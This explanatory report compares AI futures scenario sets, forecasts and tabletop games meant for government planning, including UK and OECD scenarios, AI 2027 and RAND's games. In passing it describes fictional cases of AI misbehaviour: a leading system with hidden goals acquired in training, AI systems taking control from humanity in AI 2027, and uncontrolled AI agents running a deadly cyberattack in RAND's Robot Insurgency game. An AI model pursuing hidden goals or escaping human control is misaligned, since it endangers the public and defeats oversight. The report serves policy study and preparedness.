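In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI share prices fall, and most organisations give AI systems little freedom to act. In Open Frontier, AI is as capable as in Slow Burn, but freely available models nearly match the closed ones, so businesses and criminals can both adopt AI cheaply. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI is no more capable than in Augmented Growth, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market and only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and weaker consumer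 spending cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought. In Take-Off, the leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, and its operators, who are in an arms race, dismiss the warnings.

Two pairs of scenarios now have equal capability, up from one in the first set. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy start from the same technology, but one ends with stable employment and the other with mass layoffs. Officials can see from this that capability alone does not determine what happens to jobs. It is less clear what does, because the other five factors all differ between the two scenarios, with global cooperation differing by the full four points.

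Take-Off is the only scenario in the new set at its level of capability. The first set had two scenarios with a capability of 5, one with open, unsafe systems that few people used and one with closed, fairly safe systems that people used everywhere. The office merged them into Take-Off because both covered the risk of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but their scores on the other four factors were 11 points apart out of a possible 16. Officials can no longer compare a very fast advance that goes wrong with one that is mostly safe, and the new set has no world in which anyone can download a model close to the frontier once AI has matched the average person. Take-Off does add a closed world with unsafe systems, which the first set lacked.

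The office lists the main score changes and its reasons in Annex C. It raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the workforce scenario because many firms must use AI before it can displace workers on a large scale. In Take-Off, it lowered safety from 4 to 1 to reflect the merger and global cooperation from 2 to 1 to reflect the arms race. In Slow Burn, it set adoption at 1, the lowest level it considers plausible for 2030, and raised access from 1 to 2 because developers who concentrate on selling products would probably leave open models accessible. The scenario itself gives access a 3, so one of the two figures must be a mistake. The annex leaves out some other changes, such as the fall in capability from 4 to 3 in the workforce scenario.

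These before-and-after scores are hard to compare because the office also changed the scales. In 2023, a capability score of 1 meant systems that only respond to requests under human oversight. In 2026, it means systems that automate many digital tasks and are substantially more capable than those available when the office was writing. The office lowered Open Frontier's capability score from 3 to 1 to turn it into a slowdown, but the new 1 may well describe stronger systems than the old 3 did. The top score for cooperation, by contrast, became less demanding. A 5 used to mean that countries share resources and align their rules in a world with less conflict. It now allows for continued rivalry and military use of AI, provided that countries agree on common standards. Augmented Growth's 5 therefore fills less of the gap in the first set than a 5 on the old scale would have.

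### Futures without new policy

Both sets are policy-off, meaning they assume that the UK government takes no new action until 2030. The Government Office for Science concedes that this is implausible, but it needs the baseline for comparison.

The office also deliberately left benign futures out of the first set. Most of the experts it consulted thought that the government would have to act to contain the risks and secure the benefits, so a future without new policy would be a troubled one. They may be right, but policy-off writing is only a rule for building a test, and it doesn't imply that such futures go badly. Because the set assumes that they do, it can't be used to check the experts' claim.

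This distorts a stress test more for some policies than for others. Suppose the testing agency delays every new AI system by three months. The delay gives some protection if the systems are dangerous, but if they are useful and safe anyway, it only postpones their benefits, and officials should see that before they vote for the agency. The first set includes such a case, because AI Disrupts the Workforce scores 5 on safety and 4 on capability. The distortion is greater for a large package that combines the agency with retraining, competition law and rules on open models. Every scenario has some problem that part of the package would address, so officials never see a world in which none of the package was needed.

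The same difficulty affects a key finding of the Government Office for Science's 2026 report, that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". The research behind the report may support this, but the five scenarios cannot show that intervention would prevent such harm, because none of them includes a British intervention to compare with.

The office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture, but the scenario fits poorly with the policy-off rule. Its high security rests partly on safety standards shared by allies, "including the EU and Five Eyes nations". Britain belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, so it seems to have helped set the standards and signed up to them. An official deciding whether Britain should join such an agreement cannot use this scenario as a baseline,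 because in it Britain has already joined. Perhaps the office could not make a good outcome believable without some government action, in which case the experts of 2023 had a point.

The rule also covers only the British government. The US government acts freely in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, it partners with the leading American companies and decides who may use their systems. This is reasonable because the scenarios are meant for British officials, who cannot choose American policy. US officials would have to remove their own government's actions before using the scenarios to test policies.

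### How the health department used the set

The office reports that departments across government have used its scenarios, but the 2026 report documents only one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set to test its own strategies. It reinterpreted the factors for hospitals and care homes. Global cooperation, for example, became a question of whether Britain builds or buys its AI. The department extended three scenarios further into the future and examined how each would affect patients, staff, equity and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, analysed the transcripts and revised the scenarios.

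The three scenarios were Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department assumed high capability, reasoning that its question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This excluded both scenarios in which progress slows. If a hospital trust closes training posts for radiologists because it expects AI to do their work, the omitted Slow Burn scenario would expose the mistake. The choice may suit a study of how to manage powerful AI, but it makes the exercise a poor check on spending plans that depend on powerful AI arriving.

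The case study describes how the department built and checked its scenarios, but it does not name any strategy that the department changed as a result.

### The OECD's four capability paths

In February 2026, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which sets out four paths for the most advanced AI systems. They drew on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. They assigned no probabilities to the paths and concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of them.

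Each path is described using nine OECD indicators, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, on which 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Each path also includes an estimate of the length of task at which AI succeeds more than half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

In Progress Stalls, the scores in 2030 are about the same as before, and people still have to give AI systems detailed instructions and check the results. One argument for this scenario is that there are signs that larger models bring smaller gains than developers had hoped. Another is that training models to reason step by step may not carry over from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, to other kinds of work. The arguments against it are that five years without any useful new algorithm would break with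 past trends, and that even disappointing growth in model size would probably bring some improvement.

In the Progress Slows scenario, AI's scores for language, social interaction, problem solving and monitoring its own reasoning each rise by one point, and it completes well-defined jobs that take people hours or days. One reason to expect a slowdown is that each generation of OpenAI's models has used about a hundred times as much computing power as the one before, and investors may not keep paying for that. But they were still investing heavily. The five highest-spending American companies were forecast to spend a combined $736 billion on capital expenditure over 2025 and 2026, though some of this may be for serving customers rather than training better models.

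In the Progress Continues scenario, AI systems complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction. Trends in computing power and algorithms are the main support for this scenario. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and according to one estimate developers could keep this up until about 2030, when electricity would begin to limit them. They could then train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Algorithms have also improved, and the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. These trends make the scenario feasible, but Hobbs and colleagues stress that the link between computing power and ability is a past trend and not a law.

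In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI equals or surpasses people in most or all abilities, although robots still mostly lag behind. This path depends partly on AI speeding up its own development, and the evidence on that was mixed. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26 per cent more tasks. In a different trial, experienced developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. All these trials used tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what 2026 systems can contribute.

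The task-length estimate in the Progress Stalls scenario was out of date almost at once. Hobbs and colleagues doubled the length of task that AI could handle when they wrote, which gave four hours for software engineering in mid-2030. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. METR is an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Progress could still stall, but on this measure it would stall at a higher level than the paper describes. Officials who use this scenario should update its starting point first.

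The British and OECD capability paths look alike, but they are not the independent conclusions of two groups of experts. The UK delegation contributed to the OECD paper, and the British office thanks Hobbs among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on its 2026 set. Some wording is identical. In the fastest path of each set, robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles".

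### Questions each set can answer

The OECD paths help an official plan for the size and timing of a problem. The ministry could ask whether its testing agency must examine systems that work unsupervised for an hour or for a month, since a month-long test needs different staff and equipment. The ministry can also check task length every few months as a signpost.

The paths are less useful for questions about who controls AI or how people react to it, because the OECD treats these mainly as causes of faster or slower progress. The same path can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on its cause. Progress Stalls, for example, could result from technical limits, a fall in investment, public caution or regulation. If the cause is technical, the agency may have little new to test and could manage with a small budget, but if the public has stopped trusting AI, ministers may want more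 testing than ever.

Putting four futures on a single line from slow to fast may also lead readers to settle on the middle, as the German waste study did in 1973. Hobbs and colleagues partly guard against this by adding eight variations with uneven AI abilities, such as "Simple Robots" and "Socially-Limited AI".

The British sets raise problems that would remain even if the ministry knew exactly what AI could do in 2030. In Transformation Economy, the ministry would have to ask whether the agency could in practice refuse approval to one of the two companies the whole economy depends on. In Take-Off, the American government gives its Five Eyes partners limited access several months after getting its own, so a British agency would be testing a system that others were already using. In Open Frontier, Western rules have little influence on the makers of leading Chinese systems, so the agency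 might find a fault that no one would have to fix.

The 2026 set still ties some social factors closely to capability. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that adoption could be low even if AI is very capable, for example because of laws or habits. Yet every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 on adoption. In the first set, Unpredictable Advanced AI combined a capability score of 5 with a score of 2 for use. An official who wants to know what happens if hospitals refuse to use AI that outperforms their doctors will have to write that scenario. The office has made this easier by printing the three capability trajectories separately in an annex, so departments can add their own assumptions about everything else.

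## Single storylines, forecasts and probabilities

The British and OECD teams spread their effort over four or five futures. Some AI researchers instead write a storyline, which is a detailed, dated narrative of a single future. A storyline can include the company revenues, laboratory results and diplomatic disputes that a scenario set usually leaves out. The best-known examples come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote one in 2021 and led the team that wrote another in 2025. Because these stories contain dates and figures, anyone can check them against events, as they would a forecast. This raises the question of how likely the story was in the first place, which the government teams mostly avoided.

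### Writing the future forwards

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop on vignettes, which are short narratives of how AI might develop. He wrote the most realistic history of 2022 he could, then treated it as fact when writing 2023, and continued this way to 2026. Working forwards makes a writer ask at every step what companies and governments in that position would do next, whereas most authors know their ending and arrange events to reach it. Kokotajlo found this hard. He had to invent details, and he sometimes kept a step he thought implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly.

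The scenario stayed closer to events than he expected. More than a year before ChatGPT existed, he described a wave of excitement about chatbots in 2023, training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a fight between the United States and China over chips. For 2025, he wrote that developers would care more about letting models work longer before answering than about making them bigger, which is roughly what happened.

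Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and also found clear misses. Kokotajlo had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. His biggest miss was on propaganda. The essay predicted that by 2026 AI-driven persuasion and censorship would have split the internet into territories for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong, but adds that outsiders have no good way to measure how much AI propaganda there is.

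So he predicted what developers would do with the technology better than how societies would react to it. This is a drawback for officials, since many of their policies depend on how people react. He explains that he reasoned from the existing technology to the obvious next step, and that he was lucky to get some of the exact years right. The essay is also famous partly because its predictions were accurate, so it is weak evidence of how accurate such essays are on average.

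### AI 2027

A team of five used the same procedure to write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025). They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up its own research, while a Chinese rival tries to keep pace. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the first ending, the race continues and AI systems take control from humanity. The team later added a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises because it also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

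Both endings assume the same very fast progress, so they do not give a ministry the range of scenarios it needs for a stress test. An official can use them to think about a crisis in 2027, but not to judge whether a testing agency would be worth its cost in a decade of slow progress. The Centre for Future Generations also drafted its scenarios year by year, and some share an opening until a distinctive event separates them, but its set includes futures in which progress stalls.

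The team backed the story with research supplements on questions such as how fast computing power would grow and what goals future AI systems might have. It drew on these models but did not set the story's dates strictly by them. In the story, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. The team's timelines model gave December 2028 for this milestone, and the median estimate of Eli Lifland, one of the five, was 2030.

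Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline of AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, the authors' medians had moved later, and 2027 was only the modal year, the single most likely one. Scott Alexander, another of the five authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the real world would move more slowly about four times in five.

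Writing a story forwards from the present can make events happen too quickly. Suppose a story needs five breakthroughs in a row. Each is most likely to take six months but sometimes takes much longer, so the average is a year. If the writer picks the most likely delay each time, the five breakthroughs take 30 months. But if the delays are independent and follow a standard skewed curve (a gamma distribution with shape 2), the most likely total is 54 months, and the chance of finishing within 30 is about 3 per cent. A team can guard against this by fixing the overall timeline first and fitting the steps to it.

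The story reached people who advise governments. The Centre for Future Generations used the story's projection of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own estimates, and invited Kokotajlo and Lifland into its expert group. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the story. Any effect on policy is much harder to trace.

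### How the authors graded the story

Unusually for scenario writers, the team has checked its story against events several times. It expresses the result as a pace, where 100 per cent means that events are moving as fast as in the story and 50 per cent means half as fast.

| Published | Result | What the authors compared |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the story's pace | Quantitative predictions for 2025, averaged by category |
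| August 2026 | About 70–90% | An updated list, without some of the older predictions |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead of the story | Only how much AI is speeding up AI progress |

The first grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found some predictions close and others wrong. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on fixing faults in real software, the team had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5. The story also put the leading company three to nine months ahead, while the real lead among American companies was two months at most.

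The 65 per cent depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so a plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent and the median gives 84. The team preferred to average by category, which gives the 65 per cent and makes its own story look less accurate. The category for how much AI speeds up software research pulled the average down, scoring only 17 per cent. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, someone from the AI 2027 side said this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was when the story began.

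By August, events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of this improvement may have come from the team dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from its list, including the poor one for SWE-bench. The biggest quantitative error was now in the prediction of public attention to AI. The chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, had not come true either. Like the 2021 essay, the story had been less accurate about politics and public opinion than about technology.

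METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the story. They now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. But METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

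Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's forecasting model had given such a speed-up a less than 4 per cent chance. An official who stopped using the scenario in February because events were running a third behind schedule would have had to return to it in November.

Kokotajlo treats the grading as a forecasting method. One writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, and shifts the remaining dates earlier or later. The story supplies a long list of signposts. But this works only if a slower world goes through the same events in the same order, which is doubtful. Three more years would give governments time to pass laws and rivals time to catch up. Some of the most important claims also cannot be graded this way. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody can grade the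 claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

Ordinary forecasts were not obviously better over the same period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The direction of the error can depend on the measure. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, forecasters overestimated the year-end SWE-bench score, predicting 88 per cent when the actual score was 81, but underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

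### The conjunction problem

A story comes true as a whole only if every step in it does. If its steps are A₁ to Aₙ, the probability of the whole is:

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all earlier steps)

Ten steps that are each 80 per cent likely, given the ones before, have a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The result falls quickly as the steps become less certain or more numerous:

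| Probability of each step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.1% |

AI 2027 has far more than twenty steps. Readers may not notice how improbable this makes the scenario, because detail tends to make a story more convincing. Psychologists have tested this effect in experiments. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims.

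A story with a low probability can still be the best choice for a writer who wants only one. Suppose that each of the ten steps can go one of two ways, and that the more likely way always has an 80 per cent chance, whatever happened before. There are then 1,024 possible stories. The most likely has about an 11 per cent chance, and each of the ten next most likely has under 3 per cent.

The same example shows why a story can look better in hindsight than it deserves. The likeliest story has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least seven of its ten steps right. Reviewers will usually call such a story mostly accurate, but a policy may have depended on a step it got wrong. If an agency prepared for a world with one dominant developer and several emerged, the story's nine correct predictions would be of little help.

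Kokotajlo argues that writing out each step of a storyline teaches people things that a summary hides. Someone may dismiss an outcome as absurd, then write down how it could happen and find that every step makes sense. Or they may try to describe an outcome they expected and find a hole in the plot that they cannot fix. When people argue past each other with phrases such as "fast take-off", they can also use stories to show what they mean. Writing a story sometimes leads to a question that nobody had asked. Kokotajlo says he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to understand themselves and their place in the world when he reached that point in his 2021 essay.

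This works for the ministry's own example too. A story in which the tax office buys a system in 2029 that no public body has examined is easier to question than the general claim that "public services may come to depend on untested AI". Readers can ask why the auditors allowed the purchase, and whether the supplier refused an inspection or nobody requested one. If no law required an inspection, the ministry has found a gap it can close now, however unlikely the rest of the story is.

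But the benefit goes mainly to the story's writers. Readers benefit only if they can see which steps the conclusion depends on and why the writers believe them. AI 2027 has supplements, figures and a published score, but readers of a story without these may learn only how it ends.

### Europe 2031

Europe 2031 is a five-year storyline by a group of investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff in which Europe fails to secure a competitive position in AI. By 2031 Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China or fade into irrelevance. In July 2026 a long critique appeared in the newsletter frederike, whose author shares the storyline's sense of urgency but disputes its conclusions.

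The argument behind the story assumes that AI matches the industrial revolution in importance but arrives within years, that the best models cannot be built cheaply, and that Europe's own models are too far behind. It also assumes that Washington and Beijing ban freely available models, so Europe depends on American companies, and that the United States can cut off Europe's access.

The scenario's proposed remedy is to make Europe indispensable. Europe would host 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2031, built with American cloud companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The other proposals are a coalition of middle powers, looser labour protection and a turn to robotics and industrial AI.

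The 15 per cent target comes to 55 gigawatts of capacity. Europe now has about 2 gigawatts, so its capacity would have to almost double every year for five years. If the new data centres ran continuously, they would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024.

The critic's central objection is that the scenario's authors describe in vivid detail what happens if Europe fails to act on true premises, and leave out what happens if it acts on false ones. Set out as a table, there are four cases:

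| | Europe builds | Europe does not build |
|---|---|---|
| The premises are true | Europe may keep its access to the best models | The decline described in Europe 2031 |
| The premises are false | Europe has spent billions on capacity it cannot use and depends even more on American companies | Europe has avoided the expense |

The case at the bottom left could easily arise. The 55-gigawatt figure is based on demand for this kind of computing growing tenfold in five years. If demand grew only threefold, the same 15 per cent share would come to about 17 gigawatts, leaving a surplus of 38. Europe could not simply put the surplus to other uses, because the chips suit very large models and lose value quickly, and ordinary cloud services run on different, much cheaper hardware.

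The critic also doubts the top-left scenario. The planned capacity would mostly run American models on American companies' equipment, so Europe might remain what the critic calls "a very well-equipped tenant" even after spending the money.

A defender of the scenario could answer that if officials already see the drawbacks of building but ignore those of waiting, a vivid account of waiting restores some balance. This is a fair defence of a story meant to start a discussion, but a much weaker one when the same document recommends a particular programme. By the critic's account, which rests on closed meetings that outsiders cannot check, discussion among European elites shifted within weeks from how to achieve sovereignty to how to get access to the best American models on any terms. If so, the story was already serving as an argument for a decision, and readers needed all four cases.

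The recommendations in Europe 2031 can be sound even if the conjunction problem makes the whole scenario unlikely, because a policy need not depend on every event in the story. In the scenario, Europe loses control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, but it might want its own computing capacity even if it kept ASML. The relevant probability is that of the premises the policy needs. If each premise is independent and 80 per cent likely, the chance that all are true is 51 per cent for three premises, compared with 11 per cent for ten.

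How likely the premises must be to justify building depends on the stakes. If the decline would cost Europe three times as much as a useless building programme, and building would prevent it, then building pays off on average when the premises are more than 25 per cent likely. Anyone who makes this comparison relies on some view of the probability, even if they refuse to state it.

### The dispute over probabilities

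Climate scientists have also argued about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and gave none of them a probability. The panel then used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in Nature in 2001 that officials could not tell how likely the upper figure was. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, defended the omission in the same journal.

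Applied to advanced AI, the argument for probabilities has four premises:

1. Officials must commit money and laws before they know which future will occur.
2. Which commitment is best depends on how likely the different futures are.
3. If the authors of a scenario set give no probabilities, its users will supply their own without examining them.
4. The authors are better placed to judge the probabilities than the users are.

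Hardly anyone disputes that officials must commit early. The best commitment depends on probabilities in the case of Europe's 55 gigawatts, but not in every case. A robust policy, one that performs acceptably in many scenarios, may be worth adopting whatever the odds. Setting up a small unit to track AI progress is probably one example. If a policy is expensive and useful in only one kind of future, officials have to weigh the possible futures against each other, although decision rules differ in how they do this.

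Schneider's main point was that users supply their own probabilities, and the British scenarios show how this can happen. A reader given no probabilities may treat all five scenarios as equally likely. In the first British set, two of the five had the top score for capability, which implies a 40 per cent chance of very advanced AI. In the second set only one did, which implies 20 per cent. Much of that fall comes from merging two scenarios into one, and the office did not present the merger as evidence that very advanced AI had become less likely. Other readers settle on the middle scenario, or on the one they remember best.

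The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that lead there, without being told which was more probable. This concern is reasonable, since policymakers may not read a scenario labelled "10 per cent". But without likelihoods, readers could wrongly assume that everything in Take-off, the most extreme scenario, was improbable. The centre estimated how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which a strong reference solution scores 1. Its Take-off estimate for the end of 2025 was about 1.21, which was also the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

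The premise that authors can judge the probabilities better than users is the weakest of the four. Grübler and Nakicenovic argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, whereas emissions depend on unrepeatable social and economic choices, so expert numbers would only hide how little anyone knows. Schneider's side can reply that people regularly give subjective probabilities for single events, such as elections, and that these can be scored over many questions. That reply is weaker for advanced AI, because few of the important questions have been settled yet.

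The forecast of under 4 per cent that Lifland and colleagues had to revise supports both sides. It came from people who study the subject full time and used an explicit model, yet if METR is right, it now looks badly wrong. But they could discover the error only because they had written the number down. They then went back to the model, looked for the assumptions that had failed and changed their forecasts. A scenario set without probabilities can't be shown to be wrong in this way, which may be comfortable for the people who wrote it but doesn't help those who use it.

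Probabilities are also difficult to give because people can act on them. If officials read that there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster and act to prevent it, the number no longer applies. Forecasters can deal with this by stating what they assume about policy. The AI Futures Project found in August 2026 that it had not done this consistently. Its supporting documents implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention, but some of its members were assuming there would be none. It now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Policy-off scenarios can be given probabilities in the same way, as estimates of how likely each future is without new government action.

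Finally, a probability must refer to something definite. The chance that Take-off will happen exactly as written is practically zero, for the reasons given above, and the chance of "something like Take-off" depends on how close a match the reader requires. It makes more sense to give probabilities for events that several scenarios share, such as AI that can carry out a month-long project alone by the end of 2030. An official can then see roughly how much weight the fast scenarios deserve, and a forecaster can later score the forecast.

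### Using forecasts to build scenarios

In April 2026 RAND, where both scenario writing and the Delphi method began, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). This review of attempts to forecast AGI compares expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. Large language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers had to remove citations that the models had made up. The review is not systematic, so it is more useful for its argument than for its coverage.

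They found that estimates of when AGI will arrive had moved earlier across all the main methods, and they count this as stronger evidence than a shift in only one method. The methods are probably less independent than that reasoning assumes, because forecasters read one another and react to the same new models.

The estimates also depend heavily on the exact question. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But people in the same organisation with the same data still reach very different conclusions, so definitions do not explain all of the disagreement.

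The review's harshest criticism is that researchers in the field lack the means to check their work. Too few forecasts have resolved to show which forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and few outsiders have independently tested the influential models.

Ajeya Cotra's earlier estimate of how much computing power human-level AI would need shows why such tests matter. In a retrospective that a LessWrong reader quotes under the AI 2027 grading, Scott Alexander credits her with roughly predicting the boom in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the real figure was closer to 200 per cent, and that one error was enough to skew the result of her elaborate model.

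Sarma and colleagues still see value in forecasts, since trends in computing power and investment contain information about the next few years. For longer-term planning, they advise using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for a single date. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. These planners choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, especially those for which nobody has prepared.

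Suppose forecasters give a 10 per cent chance that AI will carry out six-month projects alone by 2028, 50 per cent by 2032 and 90 per cent by 2045. The ministry could write one scenario for each date, instead of planning only for 2032, and check whether the testing agency is ready in the first, useful in the second and affordable in the third. It would also name signposts that trigger a review. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They largely assume that progress continues and do not develop a scenario in which it stalls, so the ministry would need other sources for the slowest case.

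The comparison with defence planning is limited because plans for unlikely wars are cheap, so planners can afford many of them. Europe 2031 describes a future that is serious, hard to cope with and perhaps plausible, which on this advice is a good reason to prepare for it. But this does not yet justify building 55 gigawatts. For preparation that expensive, "plausible" is too vague a standard, and planners also need to consider how probable the future is.

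They also advise making forecasts conditional on policy. An official who learns that a serious AI accident has a 20 per cent chance still does not know whether the agency would help. Knowing that the chance is 20 per cent without the agency and 12 per cent with it would be more useful. Scenarios make such questions easier to ask because they can describe the two policies in enough detail for forecasters to compare them.

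Conditional forecasts have two problems. The ministry will either create the agency or not, so forecasters can score only one of the two numbers. The numbers may also mislead even if they are accurate. Governments tend to create safety agencies when they have reason to be alarmed, so accidents might be more common in worlds with an agency than in worlds without one. A forecaster who answered literally could then give a 25 per cent chance of an accident with the agency and 20 per cent without it, even if the agency reduces the risk in every world. The ministry therefore has to ask what would happen if it created the agency and everything else stayed the same, and to describe "everything else" in a scenario that both forecasts share.

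## Tabletop games with officials

Players in a tabletop game make the hard decisions that readers of a storyline can leave to its author. They take roles such as finance minister or head of an AI company, hear about a crisis and have minutes to decide what to do, usually with less information than they would like. A facilitator moves the story on while someone takes notes. The game produces a record of what the players decided, what they asked for and where they disagreed.

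Suppose the ministry invites a dozen people to play out one morning in 2030. In the game, its testing agency has just found that an AI system running in 200 hospitals gives dangerous advice on drug doses. The player who heads the agency orders the hospitals to switch it off. The player from the health department asks which law allows that, because the draft bill lets the agency refuse approval before release but gives it no powers afterwards. The hospital manager points out that nobody has kept the paper forms that staff used before the system. A written scenario would include these problems only if its author had thought of them.

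### RAND's "Day After" method

RAND runs games about advanced AI on a platform called Infinite Potential. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, it has run hundreds of them. They follow its older "Day After" method, which puts players in the middle of a plausible crisis and asks them to work out a response. Each scenario serves both as an acute crisis and as a signpost on the way to transformative AI, as Predd, Chessen and Smith explain in *Infinite Potential* (2025). (The reports in the series share this title.)

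*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail for one scenario, Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours and need no preparation. In this scenario, they played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

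The game has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response. In the second turn, they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and repeat these steps. At the end, they judge their first decisions with hindsight. Some groups also backcast, asking what could have prevented the crisis.

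Notetakers record the issues on which decisions depend, the capabilities players wish they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wish someone had written. They also record needs that the discussion only implies. Analysts who watched the games then compare the notes from several runs. For a later report covering 26 games, RAND used a standard note template and an internal AI tool to synthesise the findings, then reviewed the result.

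RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat the games with many different groups, but this limits how deeply players can discuss the issues. In a two-hour game with 12 players, each has at most ten minutes to speak on average, and briefings reduce that further. Because notetakers look for missing capabilities and plans, nearly every game will produce a list of them. Players can add to the list without giving anything up, whereas a real committee would have to choose between backup power systems and a new cyber unit.

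### A cyberattack without a known culprit

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Nobody knows who is behind it. Players in all four runs spent time on this question because the best responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if an AI system was acting on its own, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A reader told only that "attribution will be difficult" might not notice this conflict between the president's options.

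A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. All four groups wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to switch off infected machines, but doubted that the government could do so without the help of the companies that make and operate them, some of which are abroad. It was also unclear who should analyse the agents. Some players suggested a government team, and others suggested a partnership with AI companies, where most of the experts work.

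Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. Some members thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others warned that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

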